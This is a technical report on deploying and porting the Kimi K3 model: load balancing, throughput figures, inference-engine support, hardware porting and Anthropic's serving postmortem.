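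To even out the load, DeepSeek's Expert Parallelism Load Balancer (EPLB) counts how many tokens each expert receives, makes extra copies of the busiest ones, and places busy experts next to quiet ones. LMSYS added 32 copies to DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts, making 288, which divides evenly among 72 GPUs. Balancing raised throughput by a factor of 1.49 in prefill and 2.54 in decode. Those are probably best cases, since LMSYS arranged the experts using data with the same distribution as the test. A live service has to recount and move experts as its traffic changes, which vLLM does without restarting the model.

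Load balancing helps less on a small cluster. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* tests DeepSeek-V3 on two nodes with 16 GPUs in total, using questions from three standard benchmarks. Rearranging the experts without extra copies raised prompt throughput by 5% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and by 13% on GPQA. Two newer methods choose at run time which GPU does each piece of work. Waterfill, which moves the shared expert's work to less busy GPUs, added another 1.5% to 4.7%. LPLB, which solves a small optimisation problem for every batch, added 0.8% to 7.3% when experts had spare copies and lowered throughput by 1% to 1.6% when they had none.

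None of these methods changes which experts a token uses, and all copies of an expert have identical weights. An evaluation team can therefore leave load balancing off and lose some speed but, in principle, no accuracy. If it later wants spare copies, sixteen extra experts in each of K3's layers would take only about 26 GB across the whole cluster.

### What the largest public deployments achieved

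LMSYS published the reference design for this kind of system in May 2025. It ran DeepSeek-V3 on twelve nodes with 96 H100s in total, using separate groups of nodes for prefill and decode. The attention layers were copied onto every GPU, and the experts were spread across all the GPUs in each group. For 2,000-token prompts, LMSYS reported 52,300 input tokens per second per prefill node and 22,300 output tokens per second per decode node. Running the same model with tensor parallelism on pairs of nodes was up to 3.3 times slower in prefill and 5.2 times slower in decode.

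In July 2025, LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) applied the design to Kimi K2, Moonshot's earlier model with 1 trillion parameters, on 128 H200s. Four nodes did prefill and twelve did decode, with 96 spare experts. For its GB200 tests, LMSYS used Nvidia's NVL72, a rack that connects 72 GPUs over NVLink, so the expert traffic never has to leave NVLink. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) credits this shorter delay with part of the gain over H100s, along with faster chips and more memory. A second post by LMSYS under the same title added faster kernels and lower-precision arithmetic. In tokens per second per GPU, the results are:

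| Deployment (2,000-token prompts) | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100s | 6,500 | 2,800 |
| Kimi K2 on 128 H200s | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| DeepSeek on GB200, first post | not given | 7,583 |
| DeepSeek on GB200, second post, original precision | 18,471 | 9,087 |
| DeepSeek on GB200, second post, reduced precision | 26,156 | 13,386 |

These figures describe each phase separately at full load, not a cluster running both. LMSYS tested the H100 system's prefill on four nodes and its decode on nine, although the cluster had only 12, and each time assumed unlimited capacity for the other phase. The Kimi K2 prefill and decode rates could not both be reached on the workload LMSYS describes, which has 2,000-token prompts and 100-token answers. The prefill nodes could finish 112 such prompts a second, leading to about 11,000 output tokens a second, or 4% of the 288,000 that LMSYS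 gives for the decode nodes. LMSYS's estimate of $0.21 per million output tokens also matches the rental cost of the decode nodes alone.

There is a similar gap in DeepSeek's own numbers, with prefill throughput about twice as high in its published profile as in its live service. The H100 system was also slow for each user, taking 2 to 5 seconds to produce the first token and about 100 milliseconds for each one after that, or about ten tokens per second.

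Long prompts reduce throughput much more. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* reports 226 tokens per second per GPU on GB300s and 148 on GB200s, with 128,000-token prompts and 8,000-token answers. The GB200 figure is about 1% of the best decode result in the table, although the two probably do not count the same GPUs. Cache memory is the limit. Each request needs about 4.8 GB, so even a 288 GB chip holds only about 40 requests. K3's cache takes less than half as much memory per token at the same precision, so K3 should lose less throughput. Still, agent evaluations resemble this test more than the 2,000-token one, as LMSYS cites average inputs of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens for agent work.

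### How Umans put Kimi K3 into service

Umans wrote the most detailed public account of dividing K3 among GPUs. It had no early access to the model and no agreement with Moonshot. When Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026, Umans downloaded them and had K3 running as a limited pre-release the same day. It made K3 generally available on 1 August.

This is Umans's account of its own product, and the post is at a preview address of the company's blog, so the final version may differ. The company's other pages are consistent with the dates. Its status page on 30 July listed K3 as a pre-release for selected users, with a median speed of 55.6 tokens per second, and its changelog records the general release on 1 August (Umans, 2026).

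On two B200 nodes, Umans started with the vLLM layout from the sixteen-GPU example above because it already ran other models that way. Within a day the two nodes passed its tool-calling tests. They also handled the full context. A prompt of 1,047,888 tokens took 150.7 seconds to produce a first token, and a follow-up question that reused the cache took 1.96 seconds. But the nodes could safely run only two agent sessions at once. In repeated trials with four and eight sessions, the cache filled to 95–98% and the work stopped making progress.

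The company then compared other arrangements. The speeds are totals for requests of 8,192 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, with the cache emptied before each round, unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Layout | Machines | What Umans found |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, attention copied per node, experts over 16 GPUs | 2 B200 nodes | 50–64 tokens per second for each user, but only two agent sessions |
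| SGLang, everything sliced over 16 GPUs, cache split by position | 2 B200 nodes | Room for 22.7 million cached tokens, peak of 431 tokens per second |
| SGLang, two copies with the cache split within each | 2 B200 nodes | Requests limited to 65,000 tokens, abandoned |
| SGLang, one engine for both phases | 1 B300 node | 552 tokens per second with 16 requests, 907 at the peak |
| SGLang, prefill and decode on separate nodes | 2 B300 nodes | 1,163 tokens per second with 64 requests, at least 32 for each user |

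The two-session limit seems to have come more from the layout than from the chips. The vLLM layout had room for 3.3 million cached tokens without a draft model, a seventh of what SGLang fitted on the same machines. SGLang completed a test with eight simultaneous agent sessions, at a combined 174 tokens per second. Umans estimated from memory capacity that the SGLang layout could hold about 150 sessions of 150,000 tokens, but did not report running that many.

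In the eight-session test, a draft model cut SGLang's throughput by 27%, because the engine checked eight proposed tokens at each step and kept about 1.2 of them. With one user at a time, vLLM's developers found that a draft model increased speed from 118 to 370 tokens per second on sixteen GB300s.

With sixteen requests, the single B300 node produced three times as much per GPU as the B200 pair, and a B300 costs about 1.4 times as much to rent as a B200, according to Umans. It cites figures from another provider, Wafer, that also favor the B300: 1,568 tokens per second from one B300 node and 498 from a B200 pair, with shorter prompts and a draft model. Umans put the separated B300 pair into production and recommends four B300 nodes as the standard unit. The first 33 customer requests all succeeded, but that is too few to tell much about reliability.

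A government team might not be able to match the speed of this launch. Umans processes about a trillion tokens a week and had a working installation before K3 arrived. SGLang and vLLM both supported the model on the day of release, but Umans still had to write several small patches. A team running a closed model could not count on such support from public software.

The layout work seems to carry over to later versions of the same model. Umans had K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made by training K3 further, running as an experiment on 4 November and on general sale two days later (Umans, 2026). A government that tests successive versions of one model might also do most of this work only once.

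### A layout for a small evaluation team

A small team should start with the fewest machines that hold the model and use one engine for both phases. For K3, that means a single B300 node with tensor parallelism over its eight GPUs. If the team uses SGLang, the cache should also be split by position. vLLM's developers call a single node the easiest way to run K3, and it launches with one command. Umans' version of this layout accepted sixteen new 8,192-token prompts at once while each user received about 38 tokens per second, which is probably enough for a first round of experiments. A team with only H200s can use vLLM's recipe for tensor parallelism across two nodes. A team with B200s can use SGLang's two-stage pipeline, which keeps most of the traffic off the network.

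A production layout solves problems that such a team mostly doesn't have. Its methods help only when there are many simultaneous requests. In LMSYS's H100 system, for example, one technique computes on half of a batch while the GPUs exchange data for the other half. It raised decode throughput by about a quarter with 256 requests per GPU but lowered it by 27% with 32. Umans argues for four nodes partly because a service must keep running if one fails. An evaluation can restart after a failure.

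Extra features also make errors harder to find. Red Hat (2025) describes plain tensor parallelism as much simpler to build and tune, and says that adding separate phases and expert parallelism multiplies the possible designs and kernels. SGLang's developers ran into one such error in the code that lets K3's KDA state work with a draft model. An early version recomputed one value with a slightly different formula, and the state drifted from its true value while the answers still looked correct. A team checking whether its copy is faithful will have fewer possible causes of error to investigate if it leaves such features off at first.

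The team should move to a larger layout once it has measured that the simple one is too slow, for instance because hundreds of agent sessions are waiting. Putting prefill on a second B300 node would be a reasonable next step. In Umans' tests, this roughly doubled useful output for twice the hardware and kept each user's speed up.

If a closed model fills several nodes, the team would have to split it across the network from the start. The natural starting point would be tensor parallelism inside each node and a pipeline between nodes, because only the hand-offs between stages cross the slower links. Each answer would come more slowly, since only one node at a time would be working on a given token. If the developer supplies its own engine, it may be written for one arrangement of chips, such as a full rack on NVLink. The team would then have to obtain the same arrangement or ask the developer's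 engineers to adapt the code.

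## Getting the inference software to support the model

A single command starts K3 on a B300 node because engineers have already added support for the model to the inference engine. Engines such as vLLM and SGLang include general code for queuing requests, dividing matrices and managing memory, but each new architecture also needs its own code. The more unusual the model, the more code it needs. According to LMSYS, Kimi K2.5 closely resembled models that SGLang already served, so most of the existing code applied. K3 differed from those models in its attention, its experts, the connections between its layers and its vision component.

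### What the engine has to know

The inference engine needs its own version of the model's architecture code, called a model definition. The definition maps each tensor in the checkpoint to its place in the architecture and specifies how to split the tensors across GPUs, which number format they use, and what to keep in memory to generate each request's next token. The engine also needs code to handle the chat template and to separate the model's output into reasoning, answer and tool calls.

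The names and shapes of the tensors reveal much of the model's architecture, but not all of it. For example, K3's experts use an activation function (the simple non-linear step between two matrix multiplications) called SiTU, whereas K2.5 used SwiGLU. A checkpoint stores the matrices around this function but often doesn't record the function itself. If a team guessed the wrong one, the model would probably load without any error and then write nonsense.

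### Kernels for a correct answer and kernels for speed

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on an accelerator, such as multiplying two matrices. PyTorch, the most widely used library for neural networks, comes with general kernels for common operations, and engineers can build almost any architecture from them.

KDA, the linear attention in most of K3's layers, is a good example. Each head keeps a matrix S, which it updates with every token t. SemiAnalysis writes the update like this:

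u(t) = β(t) · [ v(t) − (D(t) S(t−1))ᵀ k(t) ]

S(t) = D(t) S(t−1) + k(t) u(t)ᵀ

output(t)ᵀ = q(t)ᵀ S(t)

D(t) first decays the old contents of the matrix, at a separate rate for each row. The head then looks up the value that the decayed matrix associates with the new key k(t), subtracts it from the new value v(t), and writes a fraction β(t) of the difference back to the matrix. Finally, it reads the matrix with the query q(t).

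This takes a few lines of PyTorch, which give the correct result but run slowly because each multiplication launches its own kernel. *FlashKDA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is Moonshot's faster version, which does the whole calculation in one kernel. It takes the queries, keys, values and gates for a run of tokens, plus the starting matrix, and returns the outputs and the final matrix. It runs only on chips of the H100's generation or newer and accepts only keys and values of 128 entries. Its tests check that its results exactly match those of a plain PyTorch version.

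To produce correct output, a team needs a working kernel for every operation, and general-purpose kernels cover nearly all of them. The main exception is support for the model's number format. K3 fits on one B300 node only if the kernels can multiply with 4-bit weights directly or unpack them a little at a time. Otherwise, the team would have to unpack the whole model to 16 bits and use four times the hardware.

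All the other kernels are for speed. SGLang's first working version of K3 ran at 44 tokens per second, which is enough for an evaluation team to start on. It launched hundreds of tiny kernels for every token. It already used Marlin, an existing set of kernels for 4-bit weights, so a version built from PyTorch alone would have been slower. Besides the gain from communication, LMSYS attributes 19.9 tokens per second to removing launches and copies, 10.3 to kernels that Nvidia wrote or helped to write, and 10.4 to overlapping work that had run in sequence. After each change, the developers reran GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to check that accuracy had not dropped.

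### What Kimi K3 required of vLLM

vLLM's engineers put KDA's recurrent state, which is a set of matrices, under the same memory manager as the ordinary KV cache. Several requests can share a KV cache entry because it never changes, but the KDA state changes with every token, so a copy made a moment too late belongs to a later token than the cache entries beside it. LMSYS explains that SGLang's developers solved the same problem by queuing each copy in the same stream as the model's own computation, which fixes the order. The two are also awkward to manage together because each request needs one large block of memory for its KDA state and a very small block of KV cache for every token. By default, SGLang divides memory between the two at start-up, and a bad split leaves one pool full while the other has space.

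*The prefix cache.* A prefix cache lets the engine skip text it has already processed. With ordinary attention, the engine can reuse everything up to the point where two prompts diverge. With KDA, it needs the state at exactly that point, which it cannot recover from a later state. Saving a copy after every token would take far too much memory, since one layer's state is as large as an MLA cache for a few thousand tokens.

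vLLM's earlier design stored recurrent state in large blocks, and a match could end only at a block boundary. A prompt could therefore fail to reuse the state saved for another prompt that shared almost all its text. *A Preview of Production-Scale Kimi K3 Support on vLLM* (2026) describes the redesign, which allows a saved state to sit partway through a block. When a new request matches that state, the engine copies it and extends the copy. vLLM always keeps the state at the end of each prompt, because an agent's next turn usually starts by repeating that prompt. Operators can also have it save states at regular intervals, for example every 32,000 tokens, or wherever a second request turns out to share the same prefix.

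vLLM's developers call this the hardest part of the work, and at launch they left the feature off by default for K3. It does not affect whether answers are correct, but it matters a great deal for agents. Umans measured 89.7% reuse when it replayed agent sessions, and Moonshot AI claims more than 90% for coding work on its own service. At those rates, an engine without the feature would process about ten times as many prompt tokens. A team could reasonably leave it off while checking its copy and turn it on for agent tasks.

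*Attention across layers.* In most models each layer adds its output to a running total, and the next layer reads the total. K3 uses Attention Residuals instead. It saves the combined output of each block of layers, and every later step computes a weighted mix of up to eight saved outputs and the current one. The weights come from a softmax, as in ordinary attention, but over depth instead of tokens. Plain PyTorch code can do this correctly, but it needs many extra reads and writes in each of the 93 layers. vLLM's engineers wrote one kernel for the whole mixing step in Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels in Python, and Nvidia supplied a faster one for its newest chips. vLLM falls back to the Triton kernel wherever Nvidia's doesn't apply.

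Nvidia already had a fast kernel for experts in Moonshot's 4-bit format, but it did not support SiTU, so vLLM would have fallen back to slower code. The engineers connected SiTU to the fast kernel and checked on sixteen GPUs that each one used it and gave correct results.

Most open-weight models come with a chat template written in Jinja, a simple text-formatting language. K3 instead comes with a Python program, `encoding_k3.py`, that builds the token sequence directly. vLLM's engineers wrote their own version of the program, and a parser for the model's replies, in both Python and Rust. Their code also has to treat anything a user or tool supplies as ordinary text, so that nobody can insert a control token.

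K3 was released without the Jinja file that some software expects. Unsloth, a company that publishes converted models, uploaded a Jinja port within hours. *Add chat_template.jinja*, a user's proposal on K3's Hugging Face page, reports that this port's output differed from that of Moonshot's program in every conversation with tools. The user's own port matched the original's output byte for byte in 24,000 random conversations, but still differed in one case, when the arguments of a tool call arrive as a single string, which is how OpenAI's API returns them.

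The same user found that Moonshot's program rejects the "medium" reasoning effort setting, even though its prompt tells the model that the setting exists. The user also found that the program drops any message with the role "developer" without reporting an error. An evaluation harness that put its instructions in such a message would test the model without those instructions.

### The measured gains

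vLLM's developers measured several of their changes separately:

| Change | Effect on that step | Effect on the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| New code to prepare bookkeeping data (metadata) for KDA | 870 to 34 microseconds | 6% faster, with a draft model |
| New kernels for two kinds of exchange between GPUs in prefill | 1.7 to 4.5 times faster than NCCL, Nvidia's standard library | Not given |
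| New matrix multiplication for small batches | 8% to 100% faster | About 10% less delay |
| Merged operations at the end of each expert layer | About 20% less delay | 7% to 8% faster |

The metadata step had been slow because K3 reused code from a related kind of attention, and that code prepared data K3 never used. Removing 96% of the step made the response only 6% faster. The communication kernels mattered more than their row suggests, because the more efficient exchange pattern for prefill had brought no speed-up with NCCL.

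The developers measured these figures themselves, mostly with one request or a few at a time. The engine's accuracy can be compared with an outside figure, since the finished engine scored 93.9% on GPQA Diamond and Moonshot AI reports 93.5% for K3 in its own tests.

### How much was ready before the release

Most of this work happened before the weights were public, and Moonshot helped with it. Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July and released the weights on 27 July. According to vLLM, by 22 July its engine had the model definitions, the prefix cache and the main kernels, and could serve K3 with prefill and decode on the same machines. The remaining work was mostly validation, including numerical checks of the KDA prefill kernels.

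Moonshot shared the architecture in advance, contributed the first version of the model code and an implementation of the KDA prefix cache, and worked with vLLM's developers on correctness. FlashKDA also came from Moonshot. Engineers from Inferact, a company that works on vLLM, did the integration. Nvidia wrote the fast kernels for KDA decode and Attention Residuals, and AMD wrote the code for its own chips. Selected hosting companies tried the unreleased software with approval from Moonshot and the vLLM team. One of them fixed faults in tool calls and structured outputs before the release, according to Baseten's *Kimi K3 is here. Try it now*.

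vLLM's developers had asked for the gap between announcement and release. Their reasoning was that a developer should first freeze the checkpoint, configuration, tokenizer and message format, so that engine engineers are not chasing a moving target. The two teams had also worked together since 2024, on several models including Kimi Linear, an earlier one with the same kind of attention. A government team meeting a new architecture for the first time would have neither advantage.

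Moonshot says that an early version of K3 did most of its team's kernel optimisation late in development. That is a company's claim about its own product, but if it is roughly right, a government team with a strong coding model could write kernels faster than teams did on older projects. The team would still need correct reference code to test the kernels against.

Once the support was public, others could use it with little effort. Umans calls its own patches "small and boring". They correct how the engine counts requests and allocates memory, and add a guard to one KDA kernel. An independent contributor, Shikhar Mishra, sped up FlashKDA on H100s, and vLLM's developers tested the changes on newer chips within a day. inclusionAI's *cuLA* offers another set of KDA kernels, which a programmer can swap in by changing one line.

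New models that reuse K3's ideas should take less work to support. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a smaller model with the same three-to-one mix of KDA and full attention. But vLLM's developers still had to add sparse attention and a more compact cache to the engine for K3's direct successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The launch software was also harder to install than an ordinary release. It came only as a Docker image, a package that bundles the engine with the exact libraries it needs, and some of those libraries were pre-release versions. vLLM's recipe requires Nvidia driver r580 or newer. On a government cluster, where administrators may have to approve each driver upgrade, this requirement could delay a team longer than the download.

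### One user's attempt on sixteen H200s

*Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB: Deployment Report* is the most useful public account of a difficult installation. A user called local0state posted it on K3's Hugging Face forum in late July 2026. It is one person's report, but it includes the scripts and error messages. The user had two nodes of eight H200s, which are a generation older than the chips most of the official recipes are written for.

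The user tried vLLM first. Divided evenly, K3's weights should take about 98 GB per GPU, but vLLM loaded 130.2 GB onto each. That left too little room for the cache, even with vLLM allowed to use 97% of each GPU's memory.

The user concluded that vLLM was copying some large part of the model to every GPU instead of splitting it. With 32 GPUs instead of 16, vLLM still loaded 127.3 GB on each, when the figure should have halved. SGLang then loaded the same files at 102.75 GB per GPU. This evidence fits the conclusion, but the user did not trace the fault in the code. According to a comment in the user's script, the user had earlier blamed the weight format. H200s cannot compute with Moonshot's 4-bit format, so the engine has to repack the weights for Marlin, and the user thought this made them a third larger. But SGLang also uses Marlin on H200s, so it would have had the same problem.

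These numbers are probably in gibibytes, because the same log lists 7.95 "GB" of cache for 308,608 tokens, which matches K3's dimensions only if "GB" means gibibytes. If so, SGLang used about 13% more than an even split, rather than the 5% the report implies, and vLLM used over 40% more.

The other failures were these:

| Engine | What went wrong | What the user found |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | A speed setting from the recipe for this chip generation stopped the engine | The error message said that it needs newer chips |
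| vLLM | A layout with pipeline parallelism loaded at 47 GB per GPU, then crashed | The error came from the attention code, which apparently did not support pipelines for K3 |
| vLLM | The fast file loader ran out of memory | It held about 33 GB of temporary data on each GPU while loading |
| SGLang | The two nodes could not connect | Their network interfaces had different names, so the script now detects the name on each node |
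| SGLang | Start-up crashed with a missing-file error | Sixteen processes were compiling the same kernel in one shared folder and interfering with each other's files, so the user moved the folder to each node's own disk |

With the last two fixes, SGLang's published settings worked, although SGLang had marked them as unverified. The server started in 13 minutes. It produced 16.8 tokens per second for one request and about 147 tokens per second in total for 54 requests.

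The single-request speed is about a seventh of LMSYS's result on newer chips. The user blames the cost of unpacking 4-bit weights on H200s. The network probably also slowed it, because this layout used tensor parallelism across both nodes, so many of the exchanges for every token crossed between them. Another user later asked whether K3 could run in vLLM on the same hardware, and got no answer in the thread. A team with H200s should therefore try SGLang's recipe before vLLM's.

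The weights caused none of the six failures, and only someone comfortable with GPU clusters would have got past them. The failures occurred even though the code was public, there were two engines to compare, and others were already running the checkpoint.

### What the developer of a closed model would have to hand over

Suppose a government receives a closed model whose architecture is unlike any public one. The K3 work suggests the following list, though this is only an inference from an open-weight model.

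| Item from the developer | What the team must do if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Final checkpoint, with dimensions, number formats and tensor names | Work out the structure from the tensors, as far as they reveal it |
| Reference code, a plain and readable version of the model | Rebuild the architecture from documents and the developer's answers |
| Fast kernels, or a container with the developer's whole engine | Add the model to a public engine with general kernels, and write kernels for any unusual number format |
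| Tokenizer | No practical substitute |
| Programs that format messages and parse replies | Write both, and test them on thousands of conversations |
| Test outputs for fixed prompts, ideally with intermediate values from each layer | Query the developer's service, if it is available |
| The chips, drivers and library versions that the code expects | Find them by trial and error |

Running a container with the developer's own engine is the fastest route but the least flexible. Its kernels may need a particular generation of chip, as the H200 user found, and an engine written for TPUs would not run on GPUs. If the container holds only compiled code, the team also can't change how the model runs, for example to record its internal values.

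With reference code but no engine, the team has more work but controls the result. It would write a model definition for a public engine, using general kernels and leaving the prefix cache off. It could debug this on a tiny model with the same architecture and random weights, which fits on one GPU and restarts in seconds. The developer could send such a model well before the real weights, much as Moonshot gave engine developers time to prepare. The team would feed the same tokens to the reference code and the new code and compare the results layer by layer to find where they diverge. LMSYS describes a similar check for its K3 training software. The same arithmetic on two sets of GPUs already differs in the last digits, so its developers first measure that noise and then look for larger differences.

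With only weights and documentation, the team would also have to write the reference code, and could test it only against the developer's outputs. Each ambiguity in the documents, such as the choice of activation function or the order of two operations, could take days to resolve unless the developer's engineers answer questions.

The developer may also leave things out by accident. In *Partial Mode Support*, bibibi12345, another user on K3's forum, points out that Moonshot's API lets a customer write the beginning of the model's answer, but the formatting program Moonshot released does not. Safety testers do this to see whether a model will continue an answer it would normally refuse to start. A government should therefore compare the package with everything the developer's service can do, and ask about each difference before the engineers who built it move on to the next model.

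If a developer will hand over only part of the list, fast kernels are the easiest item to do without. Outsiders have written good ones for K3 from the public description of its attention, and slow kernels use more machine time but don't reduce accuracy. The tokenizer, the reference code and the test outputs are much harder to replace, and they are small files the developer already has.

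## Moving a model between TPUs, GPUs and other chips

A developer's kernels and engine only help a government that has the chips they were written for. The weights are the same numbers on a Google TPU as on an Nvidia GPU, but the kernels, the compiled programs and the division of the model among chips depend on the hardware. Porting a model means replacing these parts for a new kind of chip.

### The software on each kind of chip

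Most open-weight models come with PyTorch code, and PyTorch normally runs one operation at a time. A programmer can stop after any operation and look at the result, which makes faults easier to find. For each operation, PyTorch picks a kernel, a ready-made program for that operation, and starts it on the GPU. On Nvidia chips, these kernels are built on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. The torch.compile function can merge operations for speed.

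Google's engineers mostly use JAX, a Python library for numerical computing. JAX records a whole calculation as a graph, and a compiler called XLA turns it into one program for all the chips. XLA fuses small operations, can change the number format of intermediate results, and adds the data transfers between chips. It can therefore schedule communication and arithmetic to run at the same time, but the engineer has less control over what each chip does.

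| Layer | Nvidia GPU | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium | AMD GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | PyTorch | JAX, or PyTorch through TorchTPU | PyTorch through TorchNeuron | PyTorch |
| Translation for the chip | A kernel per operation, or torch.compile | XLA, for the whole program | Amazon's Neuron compiler | As on Nvidia, with AMD's kernels |
| Language for custom kernels | CUDA or Triton | Pallas | NKI | HIP or Triton |
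| Exchanges between chips | NCCL library | XLA inserts them | Neuron's own library | RCCL library |

AMD's chips are the closest to Nvidia's for programmers. PyTorch applications can sometimes run on them without modification, though at a different speed, according to Mint's *Can Amazon's new TorchNeuron tool challenge Nvidia's dominance in AI chips?* (2026). TPUs have been harder to switch to. Google tuned them for JAX while its customers wrote PyTorch, so most customers needed significant extra engineering to match Nvidia's performance, according to *Google works to erode Nvidia's software advantage with Meta's help*, a Reuters report in Business Standard.

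JAX also runs on Nvidia GPUs, using a version of XLA made for them. A government with GPUs could therefore probably run a TPU developer's plain JAX code without first rewriting it, but not the kernels written for TPUs.

### Which developers use which chips

Google trains and serves its Gemini models on TPUs (Basile, Ko and colleagues, *TorchTPU*, 2026). Anthropic (2026) says it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and matches each workload to the chip that suits it best. Meta told Help Net Security that it runs some language-model, advertising and recommendation work on TPUs in production (*Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier*, 2026). OpenAI and xAI have relied mainly on Nvidia GPUs, although in October 2025 OpenAI announced agreements for AMD chips and, with Broadcom, for a chip of OpenAI's own design.

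Supporting several kinds of chip takes a lot of work. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, an automated summary of an interview with Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, quotes him as saying "It took us years to do this". According to the summary, Anthropic built its own compilers and a software layer that lets it move work between the three kinds of chip.

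### A port, step by step

JAX code often stores the same matrix from every layer in one large array, while PyTorch code usually keeps a separate tensor for each layer. The two libraries' standard layers also store weight matrices in opposite orientations. A script that converts a JAX checkpoint to PyTorch therefore has to split, rename and transpose the tensors. If the script fails to transpose a rectangular matrix, the checkpoint won't load. If the matrix is square, the shapes still match, so the model loads but outputs nonsense.

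Some differences between implementations don't show in the shapes of the weight matrices. Meta's original code for its Llama models and the version in Hugging Face's Transformers library order the entries of each query and key differently, so the conversion script has to rearrange two matrices in every layer.

The number format can also force a change of hardware. One user's attempt on H200s showed that a chip that cannot compute in the developer's format needs repacked weights. ServerNews' *Amazon представила TorchNeuron* lists Amazon's Trainium3 with 144 GB of memory per chip and up to 144 chips per server, and gives its speed in MXFP8, an 8-bit format. A full server has 20.7 TB of memory, nine times as much as a B300 node, so K3 would fit easily even at 8 bits.

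*Translating or rewriting the model code.* Translation tools can run PyTorch code on a TPU without a rewrite. vLLM's developers found that automatically translated models ran about as fast as simple rewrites in JAX. Rewriting increased speed only when engineers redesigned the calculation for the TPU. A team that wants correct results before it works on speed can therefore start with translation.

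Rewriting a model's code by hand can introduce errors where two libraries use the same name for slightly different calculations. For example, PyTorch's GELU, a common activation function, uses the exact formula by default, while JAX's uses an approximation. The difference is tiny, but it recurs in every layer that uses the function.

Moving a model between GPUs and TPUs involves dividing it among the chips again. PyTorch code normally runs one process per GPU, and the programmer specifies each exchange of data between GPUs. On TPUs, engineers write the program as if for one huge chip and state how to split the arrays, and the XLA compiler handles the exchanges. The two approaches are hard to combine. In ordinary PyTorch programs, one process often does extra work, such as writing a log. PyTorch/XLA, Google's older tool for running PyTorch on TPUs, could not handle such differences between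 processes. Basile and colleagues designed TorchTPU to allow them.

TPUs and GPUs are also wired together differently. TPUs are connected in a torus, a two- or three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, so each chip links directly only to its neighbours. In an NVL72 rack, NVLink connects all 72 GPUs to one another. A layout that sends tokens from every chip to every other, as expert parallelism does, may therefore need redesigning. Layout mistakes usually make the model run slowly or not at all, so they are easy to notice.

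Kernels written in CUDA, such as Moonshot's FlashKDA, do not run on TPUs or Trainium, but general kernels can replace most of them at first. Arjun Desai, co-founder of the voice AI company Cartesia, said in ITPro's *Amazon targets Trainium gains with new TorchNeuron developer tool* that his team now writes Trainium kernels only for the layers that most affect speed.

A model's dimensions can slow it down on a new chip in ways the team can't fix. Basile and colleagues often see models whose attention heads have 64 entries, while current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently at 128 or 256. They suggest changing the model, but that is possible only before training, so a government with finished weights would have to accept the slower speed. K3's heads have 128 entries, the only size an earlier TPU attention kernel in vLLM supported. A model with different heads would have needed a new kernel.

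The XLA compiler builds each program for arrays of fixed sizes. A prompt of 1,001 tokens needs a different program from one of 1,000, unless the engine pads both to the same length. Without padding, users see a pause for recompilation whenever a new size arrives. Basile and colleagues were still working to reduce these recompilations in April 2026. The larger risk is that compilation changes the results, because a compiler may choose different number formats or contain a bug that appears only at certain sizes.

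The team compares the ported model's results with the original's layer by layer, as it would for a new engine. This requires either a running copy of the original or values recorded from it.

The comparison also has to cover every step from prompt to output. Amazon ran one training script on Trainium and on a conventional chip, and reports that the model learned the same things at the same rate on both, according to ITPro. That is encouraging, but training doesn't involve choosing output tokens, so the test would not reveal a fault in the software that chooses them, such as the one Anthropic had on TPUs.

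### Three faults in Anthropic's service

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and opened an investigation in late August. It found three separate faults, which it described in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025. Anthropic was then serving Claude on all three kinds of chip, through its own API and two cloud companies, and required every version to give answers of the same quality.

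| Fault | Models | Period | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed 4 September | Anthropic's API, and far less often Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI |
| Improbable tokens in answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | From 25 August; ended by 2 September | TPU servers of Anthropic's API |
| Wrong selection of the likeliest tokens | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August; rolled back from 4 September | TPU servers of Anthropic's API |

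A routing fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version with a million-token context. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing sent many more short requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many more misrouted, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. On Bedrock, the peak was 0.18%. Anthropic completed the fix on its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September and on Bedrock by 18 September.

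*Improbable tokens.* A wrong setting on Anthropic's TPU servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. English prompts occasionally produced answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic attributes the error to a performance optimisation. It reversed the change on 2 September and now tests for unexpected characters before each release.

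Claude's servers choose each token by top-p sampling, which takes tokens from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and ignores the rest. This requires sorting the probabilities, which on TPUs are spread over many chips.

In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that the TPU version of its model occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, where the model should always choose that token. Its engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to number formats. The model computed probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format, but by default XLA may convert some operations to 32 bits because the TPU's vector unit works in that format. As a result, different steps identified different tokens as the most probable.

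Anthropic does not give a numerical example, but a hypothetical one shows how the top token can be dropped. Between 0.25 and 0.5, bf16 can represent only values about 0.002 apart. If the top token has a probability of 0.4010, a 32-bit step records 0.4010 as the maximum, while a bf16 step rounds the same probability to 0.4004. A program that then keeps only tokens that reach the maximum drops the top token.

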